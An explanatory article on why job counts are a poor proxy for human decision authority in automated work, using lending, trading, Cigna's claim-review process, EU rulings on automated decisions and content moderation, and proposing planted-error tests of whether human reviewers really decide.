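# Sectors where jobs and human decision authority moved in opposite directions

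## Why jobs and decisions can move apart

Automation can change both the number of people who work in a sector and the share of its decisions that people make. Statistical offices publish employment by industry and occupation, but none publishes a matching series on who makes the decisions. Analysts who want to know whether people still run lending, share trading, or the removal of posts from a social network may therefore use job figures as a substitute, which works only if jobs and decisions tend to move together.

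The number of jobs in a sector and people's authority over its decisions may not rise and fall together. In outsourced content moderation, where contractors review posts for social media companies, the workforce grew while automated systems took over more of the decisions. On stock trading desks, most of the jobs disappeared, but a few people kept control of strategy.

### Who decides on a loan application

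*Headcount* is the number of people working in an activity, in this case lending, including contractors, vendors' staff and the self-employed. These workers are included because banks buy in much of the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, lists loan brokers, appraisers, model suppliers and outside credit reviewers among the usual third parties in its handbook for examiners. If a bank hands its underwriting to a vendor, its own payroll shrinks, but headcount may stay the same.

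*Decision authority* is the power to decide an outcome, including the power to override a system's proposal. A clerk who can only pass on a computer's loan refusals has no authority over those loans, no matter how many refusals the clerk sends out.

Authority over the $10,000 is split among several roles. *Rule-setting* means choosing the goals, policies and limits within which individual cases are decided. According to the OCC, a bank's board or one of its committees generally approves the lending objectives, credit risk appetite and risk limits. Management then writes policies that set who may approve a loan and up to what amount. The board and management can do this without seeing the application.

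A *case decision* settles a single item, such as one loan application. Retail lenders often use fixed criteria to give each application one of four results: automatic approval, automatic refusal, a recommendation to approve or a recommendation to refuse. Applications with a recommendation generally go to a member of staff. Most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic, and many managers prefer to automate as many as they can because it is cheaper. The *automated share* is the percentage of case decisions that a system makes without a person looking at the case.

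A person who reviews a system's recommendations may change some of them, and the percentage changed is called the *override rate*. The OCC's *Retail Lending* booklet distinguishes low-side overrides, in which the lender approves an applicant below the minimum credit score, from high-side overrides, in which the lender rejects an applicant above it. Banks typically cap these exceptions by dollar amount or by number per month. The committee that sets these limits can therefore reduce loan officers' freedom to depart from the score without dismissing any of them.

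*Stopping power* is the ability to halt or reverse a system in time to affect the outcome. An officer who can hold the payment on an automatically approved loan has it, and so does a risk manager who can switch off a faulty scoring model before it approves more applicants. An auditor who finds the fault a year later does not, at least for the loans already paid out. People who have both rule-setting and stopping power have *strategic control*, even if they decide no individual cases.

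*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human involvement by its causal role, and its categories match these terms fairly well. A person is a "gate" if the process can produce no decision without that person's contribution, and a "switch" if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. An officer who must sign every loan is a gate, while one who has ten minutes to veto a loan before the money leaves is a switch, even if both read the same file. The paper adds an anticipatory role, close to rule-setting, in which people set limits in advance and revise them as they see results. Its example is a car whose emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but whose braking thresholds a person can adjust beforehand. Periodic review is different again, since a weekly audit of approved loans can change next week's cut-off score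 but cannot recall last week's loans.

### Signing and deciding

A person whose approval is required can still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior learns enough to judge with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. An uninformed superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, because her own choice might well be worse and their interests partly overlap. The superior therefore has real authority with probability E and the subordinate with probability (1 − E) × e, although the superior always keeps the formal right to decide. Overload lowers E,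 and urgency has much the same effect because it leaves no time to investigate.

If a scoring system takes the subordinate's place and produces a recommendation on every application, e equals 1. An officer with time to study eight files in ten has real authority over 80% of the files. If the same officer has time for only one in ten, that share falls to 10%. The officer signs every file in both cases. The substitution is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, and much of their paper concerns how authority affects a subordinate's effort, which has no obvious counterpart in software. But the overload mechanism requires only a superior short of time and a proposal that is usually better than a guess.

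Some evidence suggests that recommendations sway people even when they have the file in front of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave participants pretrial case files, some with an algorithmic risk score and some without. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. The experiment did not take place in a working court, and it applies to loan officers only by analogy. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation.

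In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, as a decision in itself, although a bank, not SCHUFA, refused the loan. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the finding that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to refusal. A bank in that position could employ as many loan officers as it ever had, and its employment figures would not show that real authority over refusals lay with an outside agency's formula.

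Authority can also move between people. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) asks whether a system's output goes to the worker doing the task or to their supervisor. If it goes to the supervisor, frontline staff lose authority to a smaller group of people.

### The arithmetic of headcount

For work that consists of handling cases, the number of workers follows from four quantities:

Headcount = (number of cases × share sent to people × minutes per case) ÷ minutes one worker supplies

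Engineers, policy staff and managers are additional. Two invented examples show outcomes that are possible under the formula, assuming that a worker supplies 400 minutes a day.

| Invented example | Cases a day | Share sent to people | Cases people handle | Minutes per case | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, before | 10 million | 50% | 5 million | 1 | 12,500 |
| Posts, after | 100 million | 10% | 10 million | 1 | 25,000 |
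| Orders, before | 1 million | 100% | 1 million | 2 | 5,000 |
| Orders, after | 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | 2 | 500 |

Headcount depends on both the number of decisions and the share that people make, so jobs can grow while that share shrinks. Posts grew tenfold while the human share of decisions fell from 50% to 10%, so headcount doubled. Jobs would have been lost only if the share had fallen below 5%. Stock orders grew a hundredfold, which would have preserved every job at a human share of 1%, but the share fell to 0.1% and headcount fell by 90%.

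People in the posts example gained authority by count, since they settle 10 million posts a day, up from 5 million. But the number settled automatically rose from 5 million to 90 million, so the human share fell from 50% to 10%. The share seems a better guide than the count to who determines what users see. It is still a rough guide, because some cases matter more than others. Bank boards, for example, generally review any commercial loan large enough to damage the bank if the borrower defaults, so people may decide a small fraction of loans but a much larger fraction of the money lent.

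Changing the minutes per review in the formula can also shift authority. If a bank receives ten times as many applications and cuts each review from twenty minutes to two, it needs as many officers as before. A person still reviews every application, so the automated share is still zero. But an officer with two minutes is much less likely to be informed in Aghion and Tirole's sense, so real authority has probably shifted to whatever produced the recommendation, even though headcount and the automated share are unchanged.

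Volume depends largely on demand. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, used two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries and found that automation at first increased employment because demand was highly elastic, meaning that people bought much more as prices fell. Later, demand became satiated and further automation cut jobs. Bessen's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* shows that employment in all three industries grew strongly during many decades of very rapid productivity growth.

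If automation halves the labor needed per unit and the price also halves, a price elasticity of 1.5 (each 1% fall in price raises sales by roughly 1.5%) multiplies sales by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Producing 2.8 times the output with half the labor per unit takes about 41% more jobs. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same automation cuts jobs by about 29%. Employment can therefore switch from growing to shrinking as demand becomes saturated, even if the division of decisions between people and machines stays the same.

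The formula does not account for who sets the rules. The 500 people left in the orders example might write the trading strategies, set the loss limits and be able to halt everything within seconds, or they might be clerks who clear up failed orders for a system that nobody in the firm can adjust.

### Four combinations

*Opposite movement* occurs when headcount rises while human decision authority falls, or when headcount falls while people keep that authority, over the same period. Lending could in principle produce any of the four possible combinations:

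| | People keep or gain decision authority | People lose decision authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Headcount rises** | The bank hires officers, who judge more applications themselves | Opposite movement: applications surge and the bank hires officers, but software settles most cases and officers rarely depart from its advice on the rest |
| **Headcount falls** | Opposite movement: software settles small loans, while a few people set the criteria and can halt it | The bank dismisses its officers and relies on a score that it can neither inspect nor change |

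Job figures determine a sector's row in the table but not its column. The column depends on which kind of authority the analyst counts, and that choice is easy to make without noticing. In both invented examples, people's share of case decisions fell, and it fell much further for orders than for posts. Trading desks belong in the left-hand column only if the analyst counts strategic control. By that same standard, content moderation could go in either column, depending on whether people at the platforms still write the policies and can halt the automated systems. An analyst who counts case decisions in one sector and strategic control in another can create a false contrast between them.

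### Gradual disempowerment and the claim to test

The distinction matters beyond any one sector because of *gradual disempowerment*, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast this with a sudden AI takeover. They hold that economies and states serve human interests partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. They argue that both kinds of influence weaken as the need for people shrinks, even if no AI system seeks power. In the milder version they describe, people keep their wealth and the economy grows, but people's part in economic decisions shrinks.

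The claim to test is that labor trends alone are poor evidence of human disempowerment. Because the theory gives labor a causal role, job losses and the *labor share* seem natural to monitor. The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers, and in the United States it has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment directly in how people use language models and does not consider employment.

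Labor indicators can also conflict. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the labor share in twelve industrialized economies is above the level that would maximize wages, so a technology that lowered the share would raise pay. This result assumes a competitive economy, and market power could undo it. Still, if the labor share fell while wages rose, one indicator would suggest that workers were losing ground and the other that they were gaining, apart from any change in human control over decisions.

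Delegating decisions does not by itself mean losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority. It reserves "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. On that view, judging disempowerment by job numbers would raise a false alarm at a trading firm that has few traders but keeps firm control of its strategy, and could miss a loss of power where a growing workforce signs whatever the system proposes.

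The arithmetic shows only that inferring human decision authority from job figures can lead to errors. If jobs and authority moved together in nearly every sector, job figures would be a good enough proxy for authority, with a few known exceptions, and the possibility of error would matter little. Finding out how often they move apart requires measuring authority separately from jobs.

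## How to measure both trends in one sector

Measuring both trends requires a count of the people in an activity, a list of its decisions, and a check on whether the people who sign those decisions really make them. The main difficulty in counting people is deciding who belongs to the activity. Checking who makes the decisions is harder, because the measure companies can most easily produce is the override rate, or how often reviewers overrule the system, and it is low both when the system is accurate and when reviewers approve everything.

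### Step 1: Fix the sector, the dates and the decisions

Analysts should define a sector by an activity, such as deciding whether posts stay up, rather than by an industry. A definition based on the social media industry would leave out moderators who work for outsourcing firms. Headcount and authority should be measured at the same two dates, the first before the automated system was introduced and neither in an unusual year such as 2020. If headcount data run from 2015 to 2025 but data on the share of decisions that are automated begin in 2022, they cannot show that jobs and authority moved in opposite directions, because most of the authority may have shifted before 2022.

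The analyst also has to choose which decisions to follow and how to weight them. Suppose a bank's software decides 9,000 loans of $5,000 each and its officers decide 1,000 loans of $200,000 each. People then decide 10% of the loans but 82% of the money. Either measure is defensible, but an analyst who uses loans at the first date and money at the second will see the human share rise from 10% to 82% even if nothing has changed. If the conclusion reverses when the analyst moves a date by one year or switches from counting cases to counting money, the result is too unreliable to report.

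An analyst also needs to check whether people were making the decisions before the software was introduced. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum on the health insurer Cigna, which uses software to compare certain tests with the patient's diagnosis. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to this process. According to an internal presentation, it was paying every claim for the test without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that the change would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and they went ahead. They replaced a rule of paying every claim with a rule of refusing claims for some diagnoses. No doctor had been judging these claims before, so an analyst who assumed that doctors were doing so in 2013 would record a loss of authority that did not occur.

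### Step 2: Count the people

The invented figures below are for an activity in which people review posts for one large company.

| Group | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own reviewers | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Vendors' reviewers | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| Self-employed reviewers | 500 | 1,500 |
| Engineers and policy staff who run the system | 300 | 900 |
| Everyone | 7,800 | 11,400 |

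Headcount rises by 46% when it includes the company's payroll, the vendors' staff and the self-employed, but falls by 21% when it includes only the payroll. Leaving out only the vendors' staff gives a 2% rise, and leaving out only the self-employed gives a 36% rise. In this example the vendors' staff make the biggest difference, and their omission would be easy to miss because the company's figures are accurate for the people they cover.

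Omitting the engineers and policy staff changes little here (the rise becomes 40%), but it would matter a great deal on a trading desk where they are most of the remaining staff. They also set many of the rules, so the analyst should list them separately at both dates. Where people work part-time, the analyst should report a figure adjusted for hours alongside headcount. If the 1,500 self-employed reviewers work ten hours a week, they supply as much labor as 375 people working forty.

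Official statistics cover content moderators and platform workers unevenly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly payroll survey counts the jobs that employers report, so it leaves out the self-employed, including most ride-hailing drivers. It also classifies each job by the employer's industry, so a moderator at an outsourcing firm does not count toward social media. The government's current list of occupations, from 2018, has no separate code for content moderators and includes them in broader groups. The Bureau's household survey includes the self-employed, but its standard tables classify people by their main job, so they miss weekend drivers who have another main job. An analyst will probably have to count moderators and platform workers from company reports, vendor contracts and court records.

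The headcount formula gives a rough check on the result. If a company reports that people review 5 million posts a day, and each review takes a minute, it needs 12,500 reviewers working 400 minutes a day. If the analyst has found only 3,000, either the count is missing most of the reviewers or each review lasts about 14 seconds, which would be a warning sign that reviewers have little authority over the decisions.

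### Step 3: List the decisions and sort them

Each decision on the list is rule-setting, a case decision or an exercise of stopping power. Cigna's process, as ProPublica describes it, sorts like this:

| Decision | Kind | Who formally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests the software checks, and which diagnoses justify them | Rule-setting | Cigna's officials |
| Whether to pay a claim that matches the list | Case decision | Nobody; payment is automatic |
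| Whether to refuse a claim that does not match | Case decision | A company doctor, who signs |
| Whether to reverse a refusal | Stopping power, for one claim | Another company doctor, then an outside reviewer |
| Whether to suspend the process | Stopping power, for all claims | Cigna's officials |

A common mistake at this step is to enter "claims review" or "loan approval" as one decision. Each combines two decisions, choosing a cut-off and applying it to one person, so two analysts will mark the entry differently. Having two people sort the list independently reveals such entries.

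A measure of people's power to stop a decision should include how long stopping it takes. ProPublica reports that Cigna refused to pay for a patient's $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, had already had the test, so he could still get his money back. If the refusal had kept him from treatment, a reversal that late would have been useless. Appeals also reach few cases, since Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of people would appeal this type of refusal.

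For a whole system, the analyst should ask when someone last halted it, how long that took and whose permission the person needed. If nobody has ever tried, the company's claim is the only evidence that someone can halt it.

### Step 4: Test whether the human part is real

Step 3 identifies who has formal authority, but real authority may lie elsewhere. Besides overload and urgency, Aghion and Tirole note that a superior's control weakens when several superiors share a decision, because each gains less from intervening. They also observe that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. A reviewer who first sees a case after the software has finished with it is in much the same position.

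*Time per case* is usually the easiest measure to obtain. The analyst times how long a competent person needs to open and read a typical file, then compares this with the review times in the system's logs. The average review time can hide differences between cases that the distribution shows. A reviewer who spends one second on each of 95 cases and ten minutes on each of five others averages 31 seconds, but may have real authority over only those five.

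*Access to the facts* limits what a reviewer can notice. A reviewer who sees only the fields the software used can catch a misapplied rule, but not a case where a missing fact would change the answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers need to know, when they decide, how confident the system is, what drove its output and what its limits are.

*The penalty for disagreeing* may be formal, such as a lower score or lost pay, or it may be only extra work. The same book recommends that overriding should not harm careers where managers measure throughput, and that overseers' training should include cases known to be wrong. Content moderators' accuracy scores can penalize overriding. Even a little extra work appears to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations labeled as coming from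 an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong annotation when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favorably. If accepting takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, refusals are likely to be fewer whatever the quality of the recommendations.

National surveys in which employees report how much discretion they have at work cannot replace these checks because they do not identify particular decisions. The *override rate* does refer to particular decisions, but it cannot be interpreted without a further test.

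### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

A reviewer who changes 1% of recommendations might be checking a system that is right 99% of the time, or might be approving nearly everything a bad system produces.

Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason to expect accuracy and inattention to come together. They write the superior's expected payoff as:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

As before, E and e are the probabilities that the superior and the subordinate learn enough to judge. B is the superior's gain from the project she likes best, α is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favorite, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. A small increase in E adds B × (1 − e × α) per unit to her payoff, before the added cost. Software that proposes something in every case has an e of 1, so the benefit of investigating is B × (1 − α). That is half of B if the software's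 proposals are worth 50% of her best choice, and a hundredth of B if they are worth 99%. A sensible reviewer with limited time will therefore check less as the system improves.

In the original paper, α measures how closely the two people's interests align, so using it for the quality of software's proposals is an adaptation. Still, this reading suggests that when an override rate falls after an upgrade, the system may be making fewer errors, the reviewers may be checking less, or both. The rate can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back, so an override rate from a system's first months may be a poor guide to the rate in its third year.

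### Planting 100 errors

The remedy is to plant wrong recommendations in the reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer corrects. In the invented example below, two reviewers each handle 10,000 real recommendations and change 100 of them. Each then receives 100 planted errors, of which Reviewer A catches 70 and Reviewer B catches 5. For now, we assume that neither ever changes a correct recommendation.

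| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate on real work | 1% | 1% |
| Planted errors caught | 70 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Implied errors in 10,000 real recommendations | about 143 | about 2,000 |
| Errors that got past the reviewer | about 43 | about 1,900 |

Reviewer A's 100 corrections are about 70% of all the errors, so there must have been about 143. Reviewer B's 100 corrections are only 5%, so there must have been about 2,000. Their override rates are the same, even though A is catching most of a good system's mistakes and B is approving the work of a bad one.

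Reviewers do sometimes change correct recommendations, so the planted set should also contain recommendations known to be right. If r is the override rate on real work, c the share of planted errors caught and f the share of correct recommendations wrongly changed, then the system's error rate is:

(r − f) ÷ (c − f)

With f at 0.5%, the estimate for B's system falls from 20% to about 11%, and the estimate for A's falls from 1.4% to about 0.7%. If c and f are equal, the reviewer is changing right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, and the formula can't be used. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 100 planted errors, so the catch rate alone would make that reviewer look perfect.

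A sample of 100 also leaves a wide margin of error. With five catches, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 2% to 11%, so B's system may have made between roughly 900 and 4,600 errors. That is precise enough to tell A from B, but not to show whether B's reviewing has improved a little since last year.

The catch rate also corrects the human share of case decisions. Suppose software settles 60% of cases alone and people review the other 40%. If the reviewers catch 70% of errors, people have real authority over about 28% of all cases (40% × 70%), compared with about 2% if they catch only 5%. This treats the catch rate as an estimate of E, which is only roughly right because reviewers may pay more attention to some cases than to others.

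Several recent studies that planted errors show what can go wrong with this kind of test. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewing systems on them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A test that plants only false statements would therefore probably overstate the reviewer's ability. Litvak did not measure false alarms. Litvak also does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, a limit that applies to nearly every test of this kind.

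*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) suggests that where an error appears affects whether people catch it. Twenty participants reviewed an AI system's plan for a data analysis and the notebook it produced, which together contained eight planted defects. One defect was that the analysis dropped everyone who had not adopted the thing under study. Twelve participants raised it in the plan but only five in the notebook, perhaps partly because some had already mentioned it. The researchers counted a catch only if they could tie it to words the participant had written. This is a sensible rule for anyone copying the method, because people who have seen the answer tend to believe they noticed it.

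The errors in a test also need to vary in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had altered. The experts detected 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. When they could then revise their own ratings, they changed 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Counting only revisions would have shown little difference, although the experts agreed less with the wrong outputs. A test should therefore record both whether reviewers notice an error and whether the final outcome changes, because only the change in outcome measures decision authority.

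In a working office, the tester must also stop each planted error before it reaches a real applicant or patient, and must keep planted cases rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. The test's main limit for measuring trends is that nobody can run it on the past. For the earlier date, the analyst has to use old logs of time per case, staffing levels, and the share of appeals that succeeded, or have independent reviewers re-decide a random sample of old cases without seeing the original outcomes.

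### How far people defer in experiments

A planted-error test is worth doing only if reviewers sometimes fail it badly, and in experiments they do. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest case. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category of cancer risk that the radiologists believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

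| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a manager who looked only at those cases could not have told who could work without the system. When the suggestions were wrong, experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The figures do not apply directly to hospitals, because the study did not test a real product and the researchers chose the 30% error rate.

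*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation with a similar result. Among 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the level they reached without any advice. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes raise trust in a wrong answer. If that holds in a given sector, giving reviewers an explanation beside each recommendation does not show that they have real authority.

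Other work finds much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants first made their own identification and then, in some cases, saw AI advice that contradicted it. The study counted a switch to wrong advice as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output despite contrary information, and found rates of 3.9% and 9.0% in the two samples. These rates may differ from the radiologists' partly because participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, while the radiologists saw the suggestion with the image. The study also measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they failed to notice something the system had missed.

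The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorts earlier experiments by who took part. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no automation bias all used experts doing work similar to their jobs, and three other experiments of this kind found only weak evidence of bias. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias comes from participants who have no incentive to check the AI's output.

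This is a fair objection to applying laboratory rates to professionals, but it does not hold for those whose employers reward speed, because their incentives may be closer to those of online workers paid by the task. The range of catch rates, from a few percent to well over half, is too wide to assume a rate for any sector, so each sector needs its own test.

### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2 seconds

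Nobody has published a planted-error test of Cigna's claims process, PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). The evidence about the other checks is unusually detailed, though Cigna disputes some of it. Software compares the code for a medical test with the diagnosis codes that Cigna accepts for it. Cigna pays the claims that match and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor it employs.

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor described handling 50 in about ten seconds. Each month the doctors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

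At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, or about 15 days for one person working 400 minutes a day. At five minutes each, which is an assumed but reasonable figure, they would take about 94 doctors 40 working days. Dr. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. The short reviews let Cigna refuse claims it had once paid and avoid a matching rise in headcount, so a count of its doctors would not have shown the change.

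Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors refused claims without examining them. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On its fact page about the process, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims that go through it are paid automatically, and that refusals come to less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. It also says that the process matches codes without algorithms or AI and applies only after treatment, that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

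In a class action by patients in California, Cigna went further and called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, but it gave no alternative figure in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). In that report, Cigna said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial.

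Whether the software counts as AI makes no difference to who decides. On Cigna's own numbers, 94% of PxDx claims are settled without a person, and people are involved only in the other 6%. Even in those, a director who works from codes and a policy can catch a claim that the software sorted wrongly, but cannot tell when a patient's medical record justifies the test. In van Terheyden's case, an outside reviewer who had his medical record found the test necessary. One case doesn't show how often this happens. An override rate might help a little, but neither ProPublica's report nor Cigna's page of facts gives one. To learn more, a tester would have to plant both claims that the software had mismatched and claims that only the patient's file could justify. A careful director without the file would catch only the first kind.

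The dispute in the lawsuit was about formal and real authority, though not in those words. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so because they used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Discussing a related California law that lets only licensed professionals refuse requests on grounds of medical necessity, the court added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even be said to oversee the algorithm.

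The ruling came early in the case, when a judge must take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so it settles what would count as a doctor's decision, but not what Cigna's doctors did. The court also found that Cigna had not used PxDx to refuse the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. In October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

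### Two European rulings on who decides

European courts have faced the same problem under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with exceptions such as the person's consent. A company can argue that a decision was not solely automated because a human took part, so the courts have had to decide when human involvement counts.

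In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a SCHUFA credit score that had led a bank to refuse a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculates the score, and that any harm to an applicant comes from the independent decision of whoever uses it. According to the National Law Review, the court rejected this argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that this applies even when bank staff take part, if they follow the score in almost all cases.

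A finding that a bank almost always follows the score amounts to a low override rate. If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, its officers override the score 2% of the time. The officers might be following the score blindly, or they might have read each file and agreed with it. The court could decide whether the law protects the applicant without knowing which. An analyst who wants to know whether the officers have real authority needs to find out, and could give them files in which a creditworthy applicant has a wrongly low score.

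The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at what the human reviewers did when Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling, the drivers received a notice, had no personal contact with Uber, and lost a significant part of their income. Uber pointed to its staff's involvement, but on 4 April 2023 the court found that the human reviews were "only a symbolic act", in the words of the EU agency Eurofound. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the court treated the deactivations as based solely on automated decision-making, and that Uber had told the drivers the decisions were final. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold the information needed to explain its decisions. Disputes over drivers' pay and dispatch raise separate questions about authority.

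The Uber approach is closer to Step 4, since it examines what the reviewers did in particular cases. It also depends on what a company discloses, so the point about trade secrets matters to anyone measuring authority from outside. Courts had begun to require some disclosure in earlier rulings. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court required Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

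Both rulings give companies a reason to add people to automated processes. Headcount would rise equally whether a company hired reviewers with the time, information and freedom to disagree, or the same number of reviewers who click through recommendations faster than they can read them.

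## Content moderation: more reviewers, then fewer, as automated decisions grew

Content moderation means deciding whether a post, comment, advertisement or account may stay on a platform. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, hired thousands of reviewers from 2017 onward and later cut many of them, while its software removed a growing amount of material without human review. TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, is a useful comparison. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report twice a year on their removals and moderation teams, so an analyst can track TikTok's moderators and the share of its removals that are automated over the same years.

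### The hiring

In May 2017, after several people had broadcast violence on Facebook, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would add 3,000 reviewers within a year to the 4,500 it already had. By 2019 about 15,000 people were reviewing posts, many of them employed by vendors. The New York Times reported in 2021 that more than a third worked for Accenture, a consulting and outsourcing company. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) also names Accenture among the companies whose moderators Meta, as Facebook renamed itself in 2021, has paid. Counting only Meta's own employees would therefore leave out much of the growth and much of the later decline.

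More recent totals are harder to establish. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, lists a safety and security team of around 40,000, a much broader group than its reviewers. TikTok claimed in 2023 that 40,000 people safeguarded its users worldwide, but only a little over 5,000 of them moderated content in the EU (Euronews, 2023).

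Meta also lists its reviewers by official EU language, for a total of 7,932. The Spanish and Portuguese teams, which also cover posts from outside the EU, have 5,199 of them. Another 4,600 reviewers worldwide handle material, such as nudity, that they can judge without knowing the language. If nobody appears in both counts, Meta had at least 12,500 reviewers in the first half of 2025. The total was probably higher, because the list leaves out most of the 80 or more languages in which Meta reviews posts. So headcount in early 2025 may not have been far below its 2019 level.

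### One post's path through the system

Suppose someone in Milan posts a photo of a local politician with a caption that could be a joke or a threat. The stages below follow Meta's description of its system in 2025.

Rate limits cap how fast an account can post or take other actions, which stops many automated accounts but would not affect a single photo. Matching software compares the photo and caption with items Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes copies and near copies. If a person judged the original, the software is repeating one reviewer's decision, possibly thousands of times.

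If nothing matches, a classifier (a program trained on earlier human decisions) estimates how likely the post is to break each policy. Based on that estimate, the system leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a reviewer. Software ranks the posts waiting for review by how severe the possible violation is, how fast each post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A doubtful post that few people have seen may therefore wait a long time. The reviewer who opens the Milan post either leaves it up or removes it and records which policy it broke. Meta uses these records to train later classifiers.

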